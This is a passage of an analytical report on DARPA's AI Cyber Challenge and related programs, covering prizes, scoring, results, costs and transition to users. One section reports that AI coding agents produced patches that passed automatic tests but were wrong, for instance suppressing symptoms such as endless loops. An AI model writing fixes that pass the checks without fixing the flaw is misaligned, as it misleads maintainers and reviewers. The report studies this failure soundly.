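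The attackers also need enough skill for a failed attack to be informative. After winning the Cyber Grand Challenge, Mayhem entered a contest against human hackers at the DEF CON conference and finished last of fifteen, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. It was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days, but there were clearly better attackers than the seven finalists. A service that withstood the machines' attacks could still have been easy for a person to break into. Evaluators can check their attackers' skill by including some defenses with known faults, similar to the test dummies that GARD gave researchers to practice on.

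Finally, nobody should be able to score well by doing nothing. Price and colleagues recommend testing a scoring formula before the contest on imaginary teams, including one that only attacks, one that only defends and one that does neither. They had tried such strategies, and in their two-team example for the final, a team that did nothing scored as well as one that defended perfectly. To see how much this would matter with seven teams, they would also have needed a good estimate of how often attackers would succeed. Lack of effort can also be a problem among attackers, because an evaluator who barely tries will make every defense look strong. The bounties in *IH-Challenge* gave its attackers a reason to keep trying on the hard tasks.

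## The AI Cyber Challenge: paying prizes for finding and fixing bugs

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source programs, whereas the Cyber Grand Challenge had used software written for the contest. The programs included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. Teams again built cyber reasoning systems, which could now use large language models.

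The fullest account comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. They had access to contest records that DARPA had not yet released, but they are not neutral observers. One of them, Taesoo Kim of Georgia Tech and Microsoft, led the winning team, and six others work for Kudu Dynamics, which helped organize the contest.

### Entrants, budgets and rehearsals

DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven went on to the final a year later. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set out $29.5 million in prizes. Before the semifinal, up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each for a paper describing the system they planned to build. The seven finalists won $2 million each, and the top three in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

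Finalists had to release their semifinal and final systems, including any AI models they had trained for the contest, as open-source software within two weeks of the final. Commercial products and software they had owned before the contest were exempt.

For the scored round, each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. DARPA also allowed each team $100,000 of cloud computing for development. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

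The organizers tested their own infrastructure from January to March 2025 and then held three unscored rounds with the teams, each with more challenges and larger budgets than the last. Teams could not touch their systems during a round but received the data afterward. Zhang and colleagues report that both organizers and teams found and fixed problems this way before the scored round. That round opened on June 26 and lasted about 143 hours.

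### Planting flaws in real programs

The scored round had 48 challenges drawn from 24 programs, 14 of them written in C and 10 in Java. The smallest program had 16,000 lines of code and the largest, Wireshark, had 4.9 million. In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole program. In the other 32, it had six hours to find flaws that a particular code change had introduced or exposed.

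The organizers wrote most of the 63 flaws by hand. They drew ideas from known flaws but did not reuse them, because the originals and their fixes might have been in a language model's training data. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, though a system could still score on them by finding a real one.

Each piece of software came with one or more harnesses, small programs that pass data to part of it. A flaw counted only if some input, passed through a harness, would crash the software or set off an error detector attached to it, so the organizers could check a claimed flaw by running the input. This rule excluded flaws that did neither, such as a permissions mistake that shows one customer another's records.

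Because the organizers planted flaws in public software, a team could find them by comparing the contest's copy with the original. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) banned this, along with attempts to recognize the organizers' code by its style. DARPA relied on audits and the threat of disqualification to enforce the ban. A rule like this works against deliberate cheating, but it wouldn't have helped TrojAI's testers, because the detectors they tested could learn to use traces of planting without anyone intending it. A few traces remained in the AI Cyber Challenge too. At least three of the planted flaws were backdoors labeled with the word "flag", and a system could fix them by deleting them.

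### Scoring

Systems could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | What the system had to provide | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | An input that reliably triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Report review | A verdict on whether an organizers' report of a possible flaw is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A list of which proof, patch and report concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

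For the first three, the points fell steadily to half by the deadline:

points = full value × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

A correct bundle earned half the combined points of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking them to one of the organizers' reports. An incorrect bundle lost points instead. DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

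Here *r* is the share of the team's counted submissions that were accurate. Repeated proofs of the same flaw did not count for or against a team. Patches that failed the program's own tests did not count either, because developers often revise a patch after such a failure.

Suppose a system working on a 12-hour challenge submits a proof after three hours, a correct patch after six, and a bundle of the two. The proof earns 2 × (0.5 + 9/24), or 1.75 points, the patch earns 6 × (0.5 + 6/24), or 4.5, and the bundle earns half their sum, or about 3.1. The total is about 9.4 points. If the system also submits three patches that fix nothing, only three of its six submissions are accurate. The accuracy factor is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.9375, and the total falls to about 8.8. With 27 useless patches, the accurate share *r* would be 0.1, the factor 0.34 and the total 3.2.

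A few mistakes lower the score very little under this formula. One useless patch would have lost this system 0.04 points, while a correct patch for a second flaw would have earned at least 3, even at the deadline, so submitting a patch with a 2 percent chance of working would have raised the system's expected score. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers wanted to leave room for experiments while discouraging spam. A volunteer who had to read fifty patches to find one that worked would probably prefer a harsher rule.

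The bundle points mostly raised the reward for a working patch. Systems usually wrote a patch in response to a particular proof, so the two were already matched. Of 99 bundles, 91 were correct, and seven of the other eight failed because the patch didn't work.

Report review was a weak test for a different reason. The organizers sent out 13 reports, eight of them correct. The most successful system was right about 10, but a system that approved every report would have been right about eight.

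### Changes after the semifinal

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, a patch could score without a proof from the same team, but it had to stop every known proof of the flaw, including those from other teams and the organizers. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found would probably fail.

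The new rule brought back some of the contest between teams that DARPA had dropped after 2016. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team's proofs could defeat its rivals' patches and lower their accuracy. But teams had built those proofs without seeing the patches, so the test was still fixed, though broader than any team could have run alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could let systems attack each other's patches directly.

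The organizers also found a way to add software with less work. The semifinal used only five programs, according to program manager Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, and preparing each had taken a lot of engineering. For the final, the organizers built on OSS-Fuzz, an existing service that automatically tests open-source programs and already had harnesses for many of them.

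With only seven teams left, the organizers could let each one run its system on its own cloud account instead of in a tightly restricted environment. This gave teams more freedom but also made them responsible for keeping their systems running for six days.

### Results

The table gives each team's final scores and its spending on computing and AI models during the scored round. The points for proofs and patches already reflect the accuracy penalty, and the total also includes points for report reviews and bundles.

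| Team | Proofs | Patches | Lost to inaccuracy | Total | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 0.4 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 0.6 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 16.3 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 13.5 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
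| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found some real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced a total of 70 planted flaws, which put the shares found and patched at 77 and 61 percent. It later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86 and 68 percent. The old total appears in Carney's slides and in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode from that September. The corrected total is the better one to use because Zhang and colleagues list all 63 flaws individually.

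DARPA didn't explain in its correction what happened to the other seven. The organizers may have changed their minds about what counted as a separate flaw. They decided this partly after the round, by grouping the inputs that caused crashes, and the grouping could be a matter of judgment. In a program called shadowsocks-libev, for example, five of the 63 flaws were the same mistake repeated in different places in one function.

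The 68 percent patched is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA also describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The teams patched 80 percent of the 54 they identified. In the semifinal, they found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15, or 68 percent of those they found. Most of the improvement between the two rounds was therefore in finding flaws. The comparison is rough because the organizers changed the software and the rules between rounds, and commercial language models improved.

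### What the $152 figure means

DARPA reported that teams spent an average of about $152 per "competition task" and contrasted this with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is misleading because a company usually pays one bounty for each previously unreported flaw, while Carney's slides define the $152 as the cost per successful proof, patch, report review or bundle. One flaw could therefore produce several successes for each of seven teams.

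The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on AI models. At $152 per success, that total implies about 2,360 successes, or 44 for every flaw found. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' count of only about 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, excluding duplicates. The 2,360 probably includes many repeated proofs of the same flaw. Lacrosse alone generated more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

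Individual teams' costs are more informative. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system found 28 flaws and patched 19. Its full spending works out to about $1,400 per flaw found or $2,100 per flaw patched. Team Atlanta patched about 31, at $3,300 each. These figures are modest compared with the cost of a skilled engineer's time, but roughly ten to twenty times DARPA's figure.

These numbers exclude the prizes, which came to $29.5 million under the rules and $30.5 million according to OpenSSF, a foundation that advised the contest. They also exclude the teams' labor, the computing the teams used for development, and the organizers' work. These excluded costs make up nearly all of the contest's total cost, so a funder deciding whether to hold a contest can't ignore them, although somebody who downloads a finished system reasonably can.

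### Reliability and standard techniques

Team Atlanta won mainly because its system kept working. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases, and Team Atlanta scored in all of them. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth because a bug in its software interfered with submitting patches. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the accuracy penalty, but lost second place and $1.5 million in prize money once the penalty was applied.

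This explanation is favorable to the winning team, whose leader helped write it, but the scores support it. Nearly all the Java flaws appeared in the first two phases, when most of the systems were still running, so the Java scores are a better comparison of technique. Team Atlanta earned 122 Java points and Theori 106, a much smaller gap than in the overall scores. Carney made a similar point in DARPA's podcast, saying the scoreboard accurately reflected the contest but not what the systems could do.

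Zhang and colleagues also tested standard techniques on their own, including fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of automatically varied inputs until one crashes it. An off-the-shelf fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where many inputs had to follow complicated formats.

They then gave two AI agents an input that triggered a crash for each flaw and asked them for a patch. One was Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and the other was a very simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was several months old by the time of the final. Claude Code correctly patched 33 flaws and the simple agent patched 31.

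Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such techniques would have finished in the top three. This is an estimate, because no such system competed. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, and the agents started with a correct proof. A real entrant would have had to divide its time among as many as 55 harnesses for one program, discard duplicates and run unattended for days, tasks at which the finalists often failed.

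Some systems failed because of small details. One flaw crashed its program only the second time it received the same input. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but systems that tried an input only once discarded a valid proof of the flaw. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about 455 megabytes each, which filled some systems' disks.

The finalists added to the standard techniques by finding 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 14 of them in Java. Triggering several of them required an input such as a PDF with a valid form embedded in it. Random changes almost never produce such a file, but a language model can read the program's code, work out the format and write one. The systems were especially good at finding flaws the fuzzer had missed when they knew which part of the code had recently changed, and 15 of the 22 were in challenges of that kind.

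### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

The study's strongest warning is about automatic grading. Every patch from the two agents first went through automatic checks that the program still compiled, no longer crashed on the known input, and still passed its functional tests. Two people then independently reviewed the patches that passed.

Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but for 20 of those (38 percent) the reviewers found none of the patches correct. The same was true for 26 of the 57 flaws (46 percent) for which the simple agent's patches passed. A flaw counted as correctly fixed if any of an agent's three runs produced a correct patch, so the error rate for a single patch may be higher.

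Many of the wrong patches removed the symptom and left the cause. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent would make it give up after a fixed number of repetitions. Other patches damaged the program in ways its tests didn't cover. One stopped a crash in the image library libavif but produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures. Another deleted a line that released memory, so the program used more and more of it.

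The two agents' use of the language model cost about $340 in total. The review that found these mistakes took two person-weeks, which was much more expensive.

By the contest's scoring, 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches were accurate, compared with 79 percent for Trail of Bits, 32 percent for Theori and 23 percent for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were accurate, perhaps because its system spent five minutes fuzzing each patched program before submitting. Zhang and colleagues take these figures as a sign that most finalists made fewer mistakes than the two agents, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The contest also counted a patch as inaccurate if it didn't compile, while the 38 and 46 percent cover only patches that had already passed every automatic check.

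So the 43 flaws counted as "patched" are those for which some patch passed the contest's checks. Those checks were stricter than the ones in the study, since they included every team's proofs, and DARPA planned further reviews after the round. But Zhang and colleagues list judging whether a patch is really correct among the problems the contest did not cover. Some of these patches may need another review before anyone relies on them.

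### Incomplete logs and no baseline entrants

The contest was also an expensive experiment, and the organizers could have learned more from it. They designed its logs to monitor the systems and keep score. Teams chose which records to upload, and the records were not reliably in order, so Zhang and colleagues usually couldn't tell why a system had missed a flaw. They recommend that future organizers collect intermediate results and records of each system's decisions for later analysis.

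They also recommend that organizers enter simple systems of their own. DARPA's rules required teams to beat a baseline of publicly available technology to win prizes, but no baseline system ran alongside the finalists. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the 86 percent came from the teams' inventions and how much from tools anyone could have used. The fuzzer's 54 percent, which came after the contest, is only a partial answer. A baseline entrant would also have shown whether a simple system could stay running, which laboratory tests of separate techniques could not show.

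### Prizes compared with contracts

An agency that offers a prize describes the result it wants and pays whoever produces it. With a contract or grant, it would have to guess in advance which team is best and pay for that team's work whether or not it succeeded. Teams that don't win a prize bear most of their own costs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 35 of the 42 teams went out at the semifinal without winning any of its prize money.

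A pure prize would have suited only teams that could afford to work for two years with no guarantee of payment. DARPA first planned a track funded through a federal program of research awards for small businesses, but in December 2023 it replaced this with the seven prizes of $1 million. Government judges chose the winners based on a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages, giving most of the marks for feasibility and technical approach. This was much like reviewing contract proposals, but a winner that went no further in the contest had no duty to publish its software.

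The $14 million for the finalists also served partly as development money. Trail of Bits describes its $2 million as funding for a year of refining its system. Of the $29.5 million total, $21 million, or 71 percent, was for stages before the final. The contest mixed prizes with staged funding, much like a contract program in which an agency drops the weaker teams after each phase. The sums were similar too, with $6 million for Trail of Bits over the whole contest and $4.4 million for the Purdue-led team in Media Forensics.

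A contest gives its manager less control over the work than contracts do. Carney could not tell a team to abandon a poor approach, but he could change what the scoring rewarded. He thought that plenty of people were already looking for flaws and too few were repairing them, so a patch scored three times as much as a proof that a flaw existed. Such rules must be clear in advance, and any change affects every competitor. Under DARPA's rules, the finalists would vote on unforeseen disputes during a round and the program manager would break ties, whereas a program manager working with contractors can make the decision alone.

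Competition also discourages sharing. DARPA's rules barred teams from exchanging technical approaches, and the seven finalists each built much the same process for writing patches, in which a model proposes a change, software tests it and the model tries again. In Media Forensics, by contrast, DARPA funded some teams specifically to combine other teams' detectors. The requirement to publish made up for some of this duplication, but only after the contest ended.

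Finally, a prize that depends on one round makes teams cautious. Kim said on DARPA's podcast that his team worried throughout that a single bad line of code could ruin two years of work. The team was still fixing a serious fault six hours before the deadline. Zhang and colleagues think similar caution kept teams from adapting open AI models, which took more resources and was less certain to work than writing good instructions for a commercial model. Only one finalist used a model it had adapted. TrojAI's contractors could take more risks because they could resubmit a detector half a day after a crash.

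One long round was a sensible test for DARPA, which wanted tools that would run unattended. It would be a poor way to compare techniques, because a good technique scores nothing if the system running it crashes. DARPA did not fund the same work through both prizes and contracts, so there is no direct evidence on which produced more for the money.

### Conditions for using prizes

The organizers could define success precisely enough for a machine to check most of it. Anyone could confirm a proof of a bug by running it. Patches were harder to check. Reviewers found mistakes in the two agents' patches, and teams that optimized only for the tests could have been paid for patches with similar mistakes. A contest with even less reliable checks would need either many more human judges or prizes too small to make gaming the score worthwhile.

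The work also needed capable people who were ready to start. University groups and security companies had been building automatic tools for years, and some finalists had experience from the 2016 contest. Teams could practice on public software with example challenges and three full rehearsals. Where few people have the skills, a prize mostly pays people the funder already knows, and a grant would get the money to them sooner.

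DARPA knew two years before it awarded the last prize that it wanted contestants to find and repair flaws. It could adjust the tasks after the semifinal, but that goal stayed the same. A contestant who discovers that the original question was a mistake has to keep answering it or give up the prize, whereas a contractor can propose a better question to the program manager.

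## What reached users after the programs ended

Research agencies call putting a result into use "transition". It often fails because a program's goals differ from users' needs. A DARPA program has to show that an idea can work, usually within three to five years, and then its funding stops. Users need software that people outside the project can install and that someone will maintain. David Brumley, whose company won the Cyber Grand Challenge, told Eversden (2020) that a contest system "only has to work for the developers", while a product has to work at many unfamiliar sites.

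Claims of transition also differ in strength. Published software may never be downloaded, and an agency may accept a tool but never run it. A contract shows that someone was willing to pay, and a repaired flaw in widely used software shows that the work had an effect.

### GAO's audit of DARPA

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often DARPA's work reaches military users. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covered 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO found some success but couldn't give a rate because DARPA defined and assessed its outcomes inconsistently.

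GAO then examined ten of the programs, chosen at random, to see what had helped. The most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a program began, so an agency could look for them before spending any money. But ten cases are weak evidence, and the sample left out programs that DARPA had not completed successfully. Ten would also have been too few to estimate how often programs led to use. If half of all programs did, a random ten could easily include anywhere from two to eight of them.

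DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, according to GAO. Its leaders left transition to program managers, gave them little training in it, and didn't regularly examine their transition plans during reviews. GAO recommended regular assessments of those plans, more training, and wider release of technical data from finished programs. The Defense Department replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition at milestone reviews and that tailored training suited managers' short terms better. It rejected the recommendation on data. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

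Other defense programs have reported much better figures. In 2013, GAO found that programs set up specifically to support transition reported an average transition rate of over 70 percent. About a quarter of the projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for further development, so "transition" didn't always mean use. More recently, GAO warned that the Pentagon office that oversees defense research might be unable to do so effectively. Because there is no reliable transition rate for DARPA, the best evidence is what happened to each program's products.

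### Media detectors and GARD's test software

In March 2024, near the end of Semantic Forensics, DARPA announced an online catalog of the program's open-source tools. It also launched AI FORCE, a series of public challenges in which entrants build software to distinguish AI-generated images from authentic ones. The authentic images could include ones edited by other means, so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging every altered picture.

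That month DARPA also promoted the tools at the SXSW festival, on a panel with employees of Google, LinkedIn and the research company Graphika. DARPA's *SXSW Panel Replay* (2024) describes a discussion of how such tools could help organizations protect themselves. The panel was publicity and doesn't show that the panelists' employers use the software.

After the program ended, DARPA made an agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the institute will manage AI FORCE, announce the results and award research grants at academic conferences. This gives the research a sponsor after DARPA, but it doesn't give analysts a detector to use.

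DARPA said in the same announcement that it was moving the tools into government and helping companies commercialize them, but it named no agency or product. Kitware's claim about the Doppelganger campaign is still the most specific claim that the tools were used. Defense agencies could also have bought commercial detectors, which generally did better than free ones on political deepfakes. The practical value of DARPA's tools depends partly on whether agencies chose them over those products, and the announcements don't include that information.

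The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox probably had the best chance among GARD's tools for testing AI models of outlasting the program's funding, because it was older than the program. DARPA passed technology to the Pentagon's AI office, which an agency that counts handovers would record as a transition, but an agency that counts use would first check whether the office was testing models with it.

### Mayhem's path into the military

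Mayhem, which won the Cyber Grand Challenge, has the best-documented path into government. By spring 2017, less than a year after the final, its developer ForAllSecure was working on prototypes with military units. In April 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, gave the company a five-year contract. Eversden lists four users: two Air Force cyber units, the Naval Sea Systems Command and an Army center for communications and surveillance technology. All four had worked with the company throughout the prototyping.

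ForAllSecure (2020) described the contract as worth "up to" $45 million, so the military may have spent much less than the $45 million given in news reports.

The contest version of Mayhem needed a lot of work before other people could use it. ForAllSecure went through ten versions during prototyping and added tutorials. The product that Eversden describes finds flaws and shows users how to trigger them, which is only part of what the contest required. It also runs on more realistic software than the contest's simplified operating system. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)* says Mayhem is optimized for Linux and can check software before it goes into military systems. It also criticizes the Pentagon's buying practices for slowing the adoption of proven commercial tools.

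Named users and years of joint work are much stronger evidence than a press release, but they don't show how many flaws Mayhem found in weapon systems or whether anyone fixed them.

The contract's original term would have ended in April 2025. That November the security company Bugcrowd bought the developer, by then called Mayhem Security, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*. The company had raised at least $36 million from investors and had 11 employees, all of whom joined Bugcrowd. The technology has survived, but a staff of 11 suggests the company had not become a large business.

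The code DARPA released from the contest final was for DECREE, the contest's own operating system, so it was probably more useful to researchers than to people protecting ordinary software.

### Real flaws found during the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge used real programs, so its systems could find flaws that affected actual users. They found one in the database engine SQLite during the 2024 semifinal, DARPA reported at the time. They found more in the final, but there are three different counts of how many.

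| Real flaws | Who counted | Details | Patched by the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | DARPA, August 2025 | 6 in C programs, 12 in Java programs | 11 |
| 25 | Zhang and colleagues | 10 in C, 15 in Java, across ten projects | 12 |
| 27 | Woeste | Issues that outside engineers reproduced | Some, number not given |

DARPA published its count on August 8, 2025, just after the contest. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* said more information would follow once the teams had finished notifying maintainers. Zhang and colleagues later used the contest's database and listed more flaws in both languages. The count of 27 comes from *Hack to the Future* by Woeste, who works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund. The fund managed the reports to maintainers and hired the company Ada Logics to reproduce the flaws.

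None of these sources explains the differences. The later counts probably include findings that DARPA hadn't finished examining in August. The people counting may also have grouped crashes into flaws differently.

A flaw that engineers can reproduce may still not matter to a program's maintainers. Some of the 27 had disappeared because the maintainers had since changed the code. The testing service OSS-Fuzz had already found another. Others were outside a project's threat model, the dangers it tries to guard against. Apache POI, a project for reading office documents, warns users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so an input that only causes an exception isn't a security flaw by its standards.

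Woeste doesn't say how many flaws remained after this screening. The article names six affected projects, which contain only 10 of the 25 flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list. Another 13 are in POI and the PDF library PDFBox, neither of which is among the six, although Woeste uses POI as an example of a project whose threat model excluded some findings. The six may be the projects that still had flaws after screening. If so, about ten of the 25 mattered, but this is a guess based on two lists that don't match.

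This makes the patches look less impressive. All 11 patches DARPA counted were for Java programs, so most were probably for PDFBox or POI. One of the six C flaws was in the system software systemd, whose maintainers had found and fixed it independently.

The screening does undercount the contest's effect in one respect, though. Teams gave projects their test harnesses before the engineers had finished reviewing the flaws. Woeste thinks this probably helped some projects find and fix the same flaws before anyone reported them.

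### Prizes for work on real software

After the contest ended, DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important software, with a limit of $200,000 per team. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they dealt with maintainers. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects, including Android, Linux and the data-storage tool Redis. DARPA paid the teams $830,000.

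The payments work out to $10,000 per flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reports a maximum of $10,000 per project, which is hard to reconcile with the total unless DARPA paid several teams for the same projects or applied the limit to each flaw. About 41 percent of the money went unspent. Perhaps suitable flaws were harder to find than DARPA expected, or the teams had more profitable work.

This cost little compared with the $29.5 million in contest prizes, but it depended on systems those prizes had helped pay for. It also changed the teams' task from mainly passing automatic checks to dealing with maintainers who could disagree about whether a finding was a problem.

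Several teams have published their own results. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth in the contest, had found 62 flaws in 26 projects by February 2026. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. The team rated 22 of the 62 high or critical in severity. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and that maintainers had fixed nine of those flaws and confirmed eight more. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other programs. Some of these flaws may also be among DARPA's 83, so adding the totals could count them twice.

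The number of flaws confirmed and fixed is better evidence of usefulness than the raw number of findings, but it also depends on how much time maintainers have. The maintainers of the data format Apache Avro fixed all three of FuzzingBrain's findings within days, while the developers of BlueZ, which provides Bluetooth on Linux, had fixed none of five.

### Making the contest systems usable

DARPA says all seven finalists' systems are now open source. But Diecks (2026) explains in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that many of them were hard for others to reuse because they depended on the contest's own infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues point out that they were also expensive to run, while a volunteer developer may need something that runs cheaply on one machine.

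The contest had also supplied the systems with harnesses, but most software doesn't come with good ones. FuzzingBrain's developers therefore used a language model to write new harnesses, then checked that each crash came from the software, not from a mistake in the harness. Teams also had to produce reports that people could read, since the contest's scoring program had needed only data.

OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech project, addresses some of these problems. It provides a standard way to run the systems on a local machine or in the cloud, limit their spending and combine several of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) began hosting it in April 2026. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain and has accepted a third tool from the contest, though that tool had a few steps left before joining.

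OpenSSF also plans to help check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. This help is clearly needed. The OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 percent were wrong, even though they had passed every automatic check. Selecting the most promising patch from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system, but some errors remained.

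### Slow uptake by infrastructure operators

DARPA wanted the systems to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. Its program manager has briefed industry councils and introduced teams to operators, but few have signed up. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the third-place team, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organizations. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission.

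Open-source projects were easier to help because maintainers didn't have to adopt anything. A team could download the public code, run its system on its own computers and send a report. An infrastructure operator often has to give outsiders access to customized equipment that is hard to patch, and testing the patches is even harder. According to program manager Andrew Carney, conversations with operators therefore tend to focus on the ability of the teams' systems to check their own repairs.

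The biggest success in this area is a project by Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits says the project has fixed many flaws, but gives no number. The company had to build an entirely new system for the work because the contest had supplied human-written source code, which language models read well. Medical device software usually comes as binary code, which is much harder for them to interpret.

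Operators can also benefit without taking part, because their equipment often contains open-source packages that the teams have helped repair. They benefit only if vendors and operators install the updates, and many infrastructure systems are old and poorly maintained.

### Products and documented users

| Program | Public cost | Main products | Documented user | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
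| Media Forensics and Semantic Forensics | Total unclear; one team's grant was $4.4 million | Detectors, an open-source catalog and AI FORCE | Kitware, by its own account; DARPA's announcements name no agency | Ended; a research institute agreed to manage AI FORCE in 2025 |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | $55 million | Mayhem and the contest's code | Four military organizations | Bugcrowd bought Mayhem's developer in 2025 |
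| GARD | Total unclear | Software for testing AI models | The Pentagon's AI office received some of the technology | DARPA's researchers released the test software in 2021 |
| TrojAI | Not documented | Trojan detectors and test models | Researchers outside the program, who use the datasets | Ended; datasets still public |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes under the rules and $830,000 afterward, plus the cost of running the contest | Seven open-source systems | Open-source maintainers, who use the fixes; the health department, through Trail of Bits | OpenSSF hosts two of the resulting projects; teams still find flaws |

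The cost figures aren't comparable, because some cover only prizes or one grant. The users also differ, since the military units ran Mayhem themselves, while most open-source maintainers received only a report or a patch.

### What would have happened anyway

If people use a tool after a program ends, that doesn't prove the program was necessary. ForAllSecure was founded in 2012, before the Cyber Grand Challenge, and might have sold its software to the military without the contest. The contest probably helped, since it gave the company $2 million and a public victory shortly before the military prototyping began.

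The question is harder to answer for the AI Cyber Challenge because commercial models improved so quickly. In June 2026 Trail of Bits, which had finished second, began a campaign with OpenAI to repair open-source software using models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs found in the first week, and 64 proposed code changes and 51 public bug reports across 19 projects. DARPA's follow-on prizes had led to the discovery of 83 flaws in about seven months.

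This comparison is unfair to DARPA's prizes in some ways. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for the campaign, the engineers had experience from the contest, and many bugs are not security flaws. But the campaign shows that, less than a year after the final, a leading finalist could find flaws on a large scale with a commercial model.

Some finalists think their own systems still have an advantage. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws, Nighswander said finalists had been living with that kind of capability "for a while now". Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits likened searching for flaws with Claude to visiting "a fancy restaurant with no prices on the menu" and warned that a company might spend $50,000 or more and find only unimportant bugs.

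Theori sells a competing service, so its view isn't neutral. The contest systems themselves run on commercial models, so their advantage has to come from using those models more efficiently. The best test would be to give a contest system and a general-purpose agent the same programs and budget, then ask maintainers to judge the results. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using standard techniques would have finished in the top three, which suggests that the difference could be small.

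The contest's clearest benefit may have been speed. Its systems were finding real flaws by August 2025, and maintainers had fixed some of them before the more capable models of 2026 appeared, so attackers using those models could not exploit those flaws in updated software. Finding the flaws early helped even if a commercial model would have found all of them a year later, but it helped much less than creating a technology that would not otherwise have existed.

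### Conditions for reaching users

Mayhem and the AI Cyber Challenge systems reached users because someone funded more work after the contests. The military tried out Mayhem for more than three years before the 2020 contract, and DARPA offered the finalists new prizes for repairing real software. A program that spends its whole budget on research leaves this work for others to fund.

The users also had to be able to judge what they received. A maintainer can run an input, see the program crash and decide whether the flaw is worth fixing. Someone who receives a deepfake detector's score often cannot check it independently, so they are less likely to use the detector confidently, even after a good demonstration.

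Finally, someone had to help users make use of what the developers produced. Ada Logics reproduced the contest's findings so that volunteers didn't have to, and ForAllSecure wrote tutorials for military staff. Such work is unlikely to lead to a publication or a higher contest score, so a funder that wants it probably has to pay for it separately.

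## How governments fund alignment research now

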